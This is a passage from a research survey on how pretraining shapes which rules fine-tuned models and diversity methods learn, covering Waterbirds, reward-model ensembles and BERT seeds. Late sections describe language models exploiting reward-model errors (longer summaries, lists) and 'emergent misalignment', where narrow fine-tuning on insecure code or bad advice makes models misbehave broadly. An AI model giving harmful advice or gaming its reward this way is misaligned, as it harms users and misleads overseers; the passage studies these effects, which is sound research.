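where n₁ is the number of labels in the first block, which cost one bit each, and pᵢ(y | x) is the probability that the latest classifier gives to each later label. If a feature is easy to learn, the classifier soon becomes accurate and the remaining labels cost almost nothing. The measure comes from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), which recommends it because it reflects the effort a probe needs as well as the accuracy it reaches.

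Lovering and colleagues predicted that the larger the ratio of the spurious feature's description length to the intended feature's, the more readily a network would use the intended feature. They first trained a small recurrent network, without pretraining, on strings of ten numbers. The spurious feature, the presence of a 2, had a description length of about 0.4 kilobits for 200,000 strings. One intended feature, the presence of a 1, had a description length of 0.3 kilobits. Another, that the first number equals the last, had a description length of 398 kilobits, about twice the length of the uncompressed labels, because classifiers that overfit the early blocks of data make confident mistakes on later ones.

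When the intended feature was the presence of a 1 and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2, the network made no errors once just 0.1% of the training strings contained a 2 without a 1. When the intended feature was instead a match between the first and last numbers, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the training strings contained a 2 without a match.

They then fine-tuned BERT, GPT-2 and other pretrained models to recognise grammatical sentences, using 20 combinations of intended and spurious features, and reported statistically significant correlations in the predicted direction. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning. Extractability should matter most when the intended and spurious features are completely correlated, because the training data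 then contains no counterexamples. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes such a case, in which a language model fine-tuned to separate Spanish code from English prose later classified English code and Spanish prose by language. A language model can surely tell code from prose, so the feature is unlikely to have been missing.

Lovering and colleagues updated all the network's weights when they trained the classifier, so a low description length means that fine-tuning can learn to use the feature quickly. If the backbone is frozen, a different feature might be easiest for a linear head to use.

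### Pretraining for variety

Instead of hoping that pretraining leaves enough alternatives, one can ask for them. Chavhan, Gouk and colleagues, in *Quality Diversity for Visual Pre-Training*, train several feature extractors that share the first three stages of a ResNet-50 and branch before the last. They describe each branch by how little its features change under transformations such as rotation or a shift in colour,

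πⱼ(x) = cosine similarity between the features of x and those of x after transformation j,

and add a penalty exp(−|π − π′|) for each pair of branches, where π and π′ are the lists of these similarities. The penalty is largest when two branches react to every transformation in the same way. Two further terms keep each branch accurate on ImageNet and close to the predictions of an ordinary network. For a new task, they fit a linear head to each branch and learn how to weight the heads.

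Chavhan and colleagues start from the idea that recognising an object requires features that ignore its pose, while estimating the pose requires features that vary with it. They report better average results than standard pretrained features across a range of recognition and pose tasks. Extra heads alone do not seem to produce this improvement, since a multi-head baseline scored below a single ordinary network on 13 of 14 tasks.

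Such a backbone should help if the spurious feature is colour and the intended one is shape, because some branches will largely ignore colour. It is less obvious that it would help with cows and grass, because features for the animal and the ground could respond to rotation and tinting in the same way. The penalty would then do nothing to keep both.

### Finding a feature without labels

A probe with balanced labels and a diversity objective solve different problems, even on identical features. Suppose the backbone computes

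φ = (3g, b, c),

where g is the background, b the shape, and c a colour tint from a camera that took only the target photographs. In training c is always 0. On the target data it is +1 or −1, independently of the rest. The head (0, 1, 0) follows the shape. The head (⅓, 0, 5) scores g + 5c, so it follows the background in training and the tint on the target data. Both heads give every training input a score of exactly +1 or −1, as its label requires. On a balanced target set, the answers of both are also independent of the background head's, so either pair has zero mutual information. Nothing in the unlabelled data favours the shape. A few labelled target images would, since the tint head gets only half of them right.

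A labelled probe therefore gives a rough upper limit on what linear heads trained to disagree on unlabelled data can find. If a linear probe trained with plenty of balanced labels cannot recover the intended feature, those heads will not find it either. Even if the probe succeeds, the heads may fail, because they also need target images on which the rules conflict, as Kirichenko and colleagues note about DivDis.

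In the frozen-collage experiment by Teney and colleagues, diversity constraints closed about 70% of the gap between ordinary heads and the ceiling, which came from training on data in which only one picture was informative. However, the features in this experiment kept the four pictures in separate places.

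## How much does the choice of pretraining decide which hypotheses are found?

Changing only the pretrained network, while keeping the training data and diversity objective the same, can change the results substantially. In one comparison on Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy of the better of two DivDis heads ranged from 8% to 71% depending on the network. Pretraining might determine which rules the heads can learn at all, in which case no objective could find the others. Or it might only make some rules easier to learn, and then the heads could still learn the others with a better objective or a few labels.

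### Ten starting points

Benoit and colleagues ran DivDis and D-BAT from ten starting points. Six were ResNet-50s and four were *vision transformers* (ViTs), which divide an image into patches and relate the patches to each other. One network of each kind started from random weights. The other eight were pretrained on the same ImageNet photographs in different ways. *Supervised* pretraining uses the photographs' labels, and a "robust" variant also trains the network to withstand tiny, misleading changes to the pixels. *Self-supervised* pretraining needs no labels. MAE, for example, hides patches of an image and trains the network to fill them in.

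The experiments used Office-Home and a version of Waterbirds with complete correlation. In Office-Home, the networks learned 65 kinds of object from product pictures and clip art and were tested on everyday photographs. In the table, "ordinary" is a network trained without a diversity objective, which is also D-BAT's first network. The D-BAT columns give results for its second network, and the DivDis columns give results for the better of two heads.

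| Starting point | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, D-BAT | Waterbirds, DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | Office-Home, D-BAT | Office-Home, DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random weights | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 7.0% | 22.6% | 20.4% | 20.6% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 9.2% | 15.4% | 22.5% | 43.9% | 46.1% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
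| ResNet-50, robust | 20.9% | 49.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ViT, random weights | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% | 5.1% | 8.1% | 9.4% |
| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |

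For each method and dataset, the best pretrained network beat the second best by 10 to 21 points. The supervised ResNet-50 did best on Waterbirds and the supervised ViT did best on Office-Home. ImageNet accuracy did not predict the best network either. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, but finished 12 to 32 points behind the best network in these tests.

The ResNet-50s show the effect of pretraining most clearly, because they share an architecture. Among the five pretrained ones, D-BAT's accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 15.4% to 67.7%. The supervised network did best, probably because ImageNet's labels include dozens of kinds of bird.

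The Office-Home results have less to do with diversity than with good features making better classifiers. The supervised ViT was already almost 15 points ahead after ordinary training, and D-BAT's second network was never much more than six points better than its first. On Waterbirds, however, the second network sometimes learned something quite different from the first. Accuracy rose from 11.9% for the first network to 55.5% for the second when both started from the MAE weights. It hardly changed with the MoCo-v2 weights, although the first MoCo-v2 network was the best of all ten. We therefore can't tell from a network's accuracy after ordinary training whether a better rule would be easy to find.

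Some of the failures can't be due to missing features. Starting from the DINO weights, DivDis scored 10.3% on Office-Home, while ordinary training reached 55.5% and D-BAT 61.6%. Benoit and colleagues used the same optimizer and step size for DivDis on every network, which may not have suited this ViT. The differences in the table partly reflect how well the training setup suited each network.

Benoit and colleagues don't state which layers they trained. They describe some networks as trained "from scratch" and others as starting from pretrained weights, so they probably updated every layer. If so, the table shows how much pretraining matters even when training can change the features.

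### Easy to learn, but wrong

It would be natural to suspect that networks without pretraining disagree in meaningless ways, as in the Hadamard-code construction. Benoit and colleagues tested this with an *agreement score*. They labelled images with the rule a network had found, trained two new networks on those labels from different random weights, and measured how often the two agreed on other images:

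AS(h) = P[ g₁(x) = g₂(x) ],

where h is the rule and g₁ and g₂ are the new networks. If the rule follows some regular property of the images, both networks should pick it up and agree. If it is noise, they will often differ.

| Rule on Waterbirds | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.84 | 100% |
| True labels in training, random labels elsewhere | 0.55 | 50% |
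| D-BAT, random weights | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, random weights | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.86 | 81.3% |

All four learned rules were orderly. The networks that started from random weights found wrong alternatives that other networks could learn at least as easily as the true rule. Pretraining changed which orderly rule the method found. The networks used to compute the score also started from random weights, so the score measures how easily an untrained network can learn a rule. This may be why the rules from pretrained networks scored slightly lower.

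Training more hypotheses did not make up for a worse choice of pretraining. On Waterbirds with the supervised ViT, D-BAT's second network scored 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth each scored about 45%. With MoCo-v2, the best DivDis head stayed between 48% and 52% as the number of heads rose from two to five. On Office-Home, the best result with five hypotheses was within three points of the result with two.

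DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with a few. Benoit and colleagues tentatively suggest that averaging the diversity loss over all pairs of heads makes it hard to optimise beyond about eight heads, and they propose penalising the most similar pair instead. So there may have been more rules that DivDis failed to find.

Another experiment helps explain why no starting point is best everywhere. Benoit and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and added two artificial rules, one easy for a fully connected network to learn and the other easy for a ResNet-18. Both rules gave the correct answer on every training image. In one target set, the rule that was easy for the fully connected network was always wrong, and the other was right half the time. D-BAT then reached 89.2% with the fully connected network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they swapped the roles of the two rules,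 it reached 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with the ResNet.

This experiment varied the architecture, but pretraining should matter in the same way. It also influences what D-BAT's first network learns, and therefore whether the target data contradict what that network learned. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving each hypothesis a different architecture and a different kind of pretraining.

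### Twenty-five reward models

Comparing kinds of pretraining changes many things at once. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, changed only the random seed. They pretrained T5, Google's language model, five times at each of three sizes. The seed determined the starting weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size.

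On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, accuracy on comparisons of summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models differed when they had to choose the best of many new answers. The table shows how often two reward models chose the same one of 64 summaries, or of 32 replies in a dialogue. Two models choosing at random would agree about 2% and 3% of the time, respectively.

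| Model size (parameters) | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Dialogue, same pretraining seed | Dialogue, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 58.9% | 30.3% | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| 770 million | 54.6% | 26.0% | 50.6% | 32.4% |
| 3 billion | 43.3% | 26.2% | 46.6% | 34.5% |

Models with different pretraining seeds agreed much less often than models with the same one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, from 29 points to 17 on summaries and from 23 to 12 on dialogue, mostly because models with the same pretraining seed agreed less. The fine-tuning seed therefore seems to account for more of the variety in larger models.

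Reward models with the same pretraining seed also shared errors. When a three-billion-parameter model selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above average. Models from the same pretraining run scored it 1.96 points above average, and models from other runs scored it 1.68 points above. Part of the apparent improvement was therefore an error that the related models were more likely to repeat.

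Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged the scores of five reward models at a time. The next table shows how often a larger reward model scored the chosen answer above one from the original language model.

| Task and model size | One reward model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| Summaries, 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
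| Summaries, 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, 220 million | 72.7% | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Dialogue, 770 million | 75.9% | 77.6% | 79.2% |
| Dialogue, 3 billion | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

Varying the pretraining seed roughly doubled the benefit of an ensemble on summaries and helped less on dialogue. The larger reward model that judged these results had learned from the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might share some of their errors. When a separate language model judged the largest models' choices instead, varying the pretraining seed had a significant advantage for summaries but not for dialogue.

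The results were similar but less consistent when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to maximise the averaged reward. They used a larger reward model to score the trained language model. With 770-million-parameter reward models and the weakest penalty for straying from the original summariser, the score was 1.43 after training with a single reward model, 1.56 with five that differed only in fine-tuning seed, and 2.04 with five that differed in pretraining seed. At three billion parameters, the two kinds of ensemble scored almost the same, at 2.36 and 2.37. When the ensembles used the median reward instead of the mean, the one with varied pretraining again scored higher, at 2.43 against 2.21.

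Some errors remained even when every member of the ensemble had a different pretraining seed. Training against such an ensemble doubled both the length of summaries and the length of the longest passage copied from the original post. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, but about half of the dialogue models' answers after training against the ensemble or against any of three of its members.

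These errors probably have different origins. Any reward model could learn the preference for length from the preference data, where the preferred summaries were slightly longer. The preference for lists has no such obvious source. It might come from something in the architecture or in the text that all five pretraining runs sampled, neither of which changes with the seed.

### An earlier negative result

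Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, fine-tuned ensembles of reward models from one pretrained language model. Each model had its own randomly initialized last layer and was trained on its own random half of the preference data. They selected for human labeling the 4,096 comparisons on which the models disagreed most. This worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

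To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose exact probabilities they knew. Disagreement between the ensemble members was only weakly related to their error. The rank correlation rose from 0.25 with three members to 0.36 with 42, where disagreement still explained only about 13% of the variation in error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained model. They describe a trade-off in which members must stay close to the pretrained model to benefit from it, but staying close makes them alike.

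The experiments on T5 support this suspicion, though Gleave and Irving did not test it with several pretrained models. Sharing a backbone can't be the whole explanation, because the heads that Asghari and colleagues trained also shared one, and their disagreements still helped to select useful comparisons. Asghari and colleagues' system could generate new pairs of answers, while Gleave and Irving could only choose among existing pairs, which they acknowledge may underestimate the benefit.

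### Why fine-tuned copies stay close

Fine-tuning may produce similar models because it moves the weights only a short way. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) compared image networks fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights with networks trained from random weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights of two networks was 178 if they were fine-tuned and 822 if they were trained from random weights. On chest X-rays, the distances were much closer, at 200 and 255 respectively.

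The copies also moved partly in the same direction. On clip art, a copy ended up about 157 units from the pretrained weights, and two copies ended up about 178 units apart. If they had moved in unrelated directions, they would have been about 222 units apart. The cosine between their movements was therefore roughly 0.36, which is very high for vectors with millions of entries.

Distance alone doesn't show whether two solutions are of the same kind, so Neyshabur and colleagues also tested the networks between them:

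θ(α) = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α between 0 and 1,

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two trained networks. If accuracy stays high all along this line, the two networks lie in one low-loss region, often called a *basin*. If it falls in the middle, there is a *barrier* between them. Two fine-tuned copies had no barrier between them. Two networks trained from scratch did, even when both had started from the same random weights. Fine-tuned copies also made more of the same mistakes.

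Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, tried to get more variety by leaving this region. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s from five separate supervised pretraining runs. On SUN-397, a set of photographs of places, five fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network reached a combined accuracy of 62.2%, while five networks with different pretraining reached 64.7%. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 85.7% and 86.8%.

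They then increased the step size and the length of training so that networks starting from one pretrained network would move further from it. This improved the ensemble up to a point, but beyond that the networks left the region, lost the benefit of pretraining and became less accurate, as did the ensemble. The best approach was to fine-tune one network normally and then train several others from it, each with a temporary rise in step size. This ensemble reached 64.2% on SUN-397 and 86.3% on CIFAR-100, which closed most of the gap to the ensembles with varied pretraining, but the approach did not improve results on the easier CIFAR-10.

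These experiments measured accuracy on ordinary test images, so they don't show how many rules a single region contains. A single region can contain opposite rules. The loss of a linear head on a frozen backbone is convex, so there is never a barrier between two heads. In the worked example, every head on the line from the background head (⅓, 0) to the shape head (0, 1) scores the training inputs perfectly. Halfway along the line, at (1/6, 1/2), the conflict input scores zero and the rule changes from background to shape. A diversity objective may therefore be able to find a second rule without leaving the region around the pretrained weights.

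### One BERT, many behaviours

An experiment on text suggests that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network can behave differently. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MultiNLI, changing only the starting weights of the head and the order of the data. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test sentences.

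They then tested the models on sentence pairs that swap subject and object, like the earlier one about the lawyer and the judge. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Different fine-tuning seeds therefore produced very different behaviour, with no diversity objective and no change in pretraining.

Chance on these questions was 50%, so even the best of the 100 models was only modestly better than guessing. Some models relied entirely on shared words and others much less, but none reliably used information about who did what to whom. BERT's features do contain this information, as Lovering and colleagues noted, so the difficulty was getting fine-tuning to use it.

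Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the weights of these 100 models. They measured the barrier between two models as the largest value along the line of

L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − [ αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂) ],

which is the amount by which the loss of a blended model exceeds the blend of the two losses. Unlike the image networks, the models fell into two groups with large barriers between them. Those in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. Those in the larger group paid attention to grammar but relied on a different shortcut, accepting any complete clause of the first sentence as true. Such a model would conclude from "if the artist slept, the actor ran" that the artist slept.

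The groups also formed early. Juneja and colleagues followed models as they trained on a related task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the border between groups sometimes crossed into the better one, but models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it, so longer training would not have corrected those in the worse group.

One pretrained model can thus lead to at least two different rules by chance. Both rules were shortcuts, though, which suggests that pretraining and the training data made the shortcuts easier to learn than the intended rule.

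### Mixing pretrained models

If pretraining makes some rules easy and others hard, combining differently pretrained models should give more variety than fine-tuning one model repeatedly. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) tested this on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, using ResNet-50s pretrained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million labelled images.

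| Source of variety | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (one network) | 70.6% |
| Fine-tuning seeds | 74.9% |
| Fine-tuning settings, such as step size | 75.6% |
| Pretraining seeds | 76.5% |
| Pretraining on different parts of JFT | 76.4% |
| Both kinds of pretraining variety | 76.8% |
| Both kinds, plus varied image augmentation in fine-tuning | 77.6% |

Each network in the ensembles with varied pretraining was also tried with four step-size schedules, so the third row is the fairest comparison. Compared with that row, varying the pretraining seed gave an advantage of about one point. On altered versions of ImageNet, varied pretraining beat varied fine-tuning settings by 2.2 points on average. Pretraining networks on different parts of the data was no more useful than pretraining them all on the same data with different seeds.

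In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) paired a standard ResNet-50 with many other models of similar ImageNet accuracy and counted the images that only one of the two classified correctly. The count was lowest when the models differed only in random seed. It was higher when they differed in settings, then architecture, then training objective, and highest when they had learned from different data.

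The ResNet-50's most different partner was ALIGN, a model trained to match images with text. The ResNet-50 scored 76.5% and ALIGN 75.5%, but together they reached 83.4%. CLIP was better at recognising human-made objects, while the ResNet-50 was better at nature. When two models differed only in architecture, their strengths did not divide by class in this way.

The brain-encoding results of Ying and colleagues support the same conclusion. But none of these studies used data with complete correlation, and a model that is better at recognising cows may still use the grass.

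### Narrow and general misbehaviour

In one case from recent work on language models, two rules fit the same fine-tuning data and pretraining seems to favour one of them. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with hidden security flaws. The model then also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. Later studies got similar results by training models on harmful advice, such as risky financial advice.

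Like the pictures of cows on grass, the training examples fit both a narrow rule (give bad advice about money) and a general one (give bad advice about everything). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite Soligo and others (2026), who found the general rule much easier to reach than the narrow one, according to measures of efficiency and stability.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the narrow solution by varying the learning-rate schedule while fine-tuning low-rank adapters for the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the financial advice. The conference abstract of *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports 29 schedules. No run fitted the training data equally well while behaving clearly better elsewhere. The few apparent exceptions shrank as they collected more answers from each model, as one would expect if the exceptions were noise.

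This is weaker evidence against reaching the narrow rule than it may seem, because the loss did not reward a run for differing from the others. The collage networks also missed the other pictures until a diversity objective was added to their loss.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that the models' earlier training mattered. A model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation between questions in how harmless its answers were afterwards. On everyday questions, the harmlessness of the fine-tuned model's answers correlated with that of the original pretrained model's answers at 0.30 on average. But fine-tuning the same model on different data gave different patterns of misbehaviour, so the earlier training did not decide the outcome alone.

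These models may not have learned a general rule of giving harmful advice. Zhang and colleagues also trained on chemistry answers written by people, and even the highest-rated answers caused some misbehaviour in other areas, though less than the lowest-rated ones. Further training of any kind may weaken a model's safety training, which would explain part of the effect.

Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families and methods, even with a single rank-1 adapter, but cites evidence that the measured amount of misalignment changes substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect much more brittle. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misbehaviour almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length.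 When the lengths were matched, the models could be made to misbehave and recover repeatedly.

If a rank-1 adapter is enough to learn the general rule, that rule must need only a very small change to the pretrained model. That would explain why fine-tuning finds it first. This doesn't rule out learning the narrow rule, which Soligo and others must have done to compare the two.

### Unreachable, or only harder to find?

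Pretraining can make a rule impossible for heads on a frozen backbone to learn, as when the worked example lost its shape feature. But the evidence that this happens often is weak. Networks trained from random weights on Waterbirds failed to learn the bird rule, but this was probably because they had too few images. HyRe's failure on WILDS is not good evidence either, because retraining the last layer with more labels did much better on two of the tasks.

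When training can change all the weights, the evidence more strongly suggests that pretraining makes some hypotheses easier to find. Starting from the same MAE weights, D-BAT raised worst-group accuracy from 11.9% to 55.5%, so ordinary training had missed an available rule that was better. DivDis and D-BAT got very different results from the same DINO weights. In language models, how easily a feature can be extracted predicts whether fine-tuning will use it, and one BERT model produced two kinds of shortcut depending on the seed. A strict limit set by pretraining would not explain any of these results.

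A rule that is hard to learn may be almost as difficult to find as one that cannot be learned. A diversity objective selects the easiest rule that fits the labels and differs enough from the first, and many such rules may be easier to learn than the intended one. On Waterbirds, the second rules found from random weights were orderly, easy to learn and wrong. In the experiments by Benoit and colleagues, adding a third, fourth and fifth hypothesis did not lead to harder rules, although adding more hypotheses should eventually do so. Changing the pretrained network had a larger effect, probably because it changed which rules were found first.
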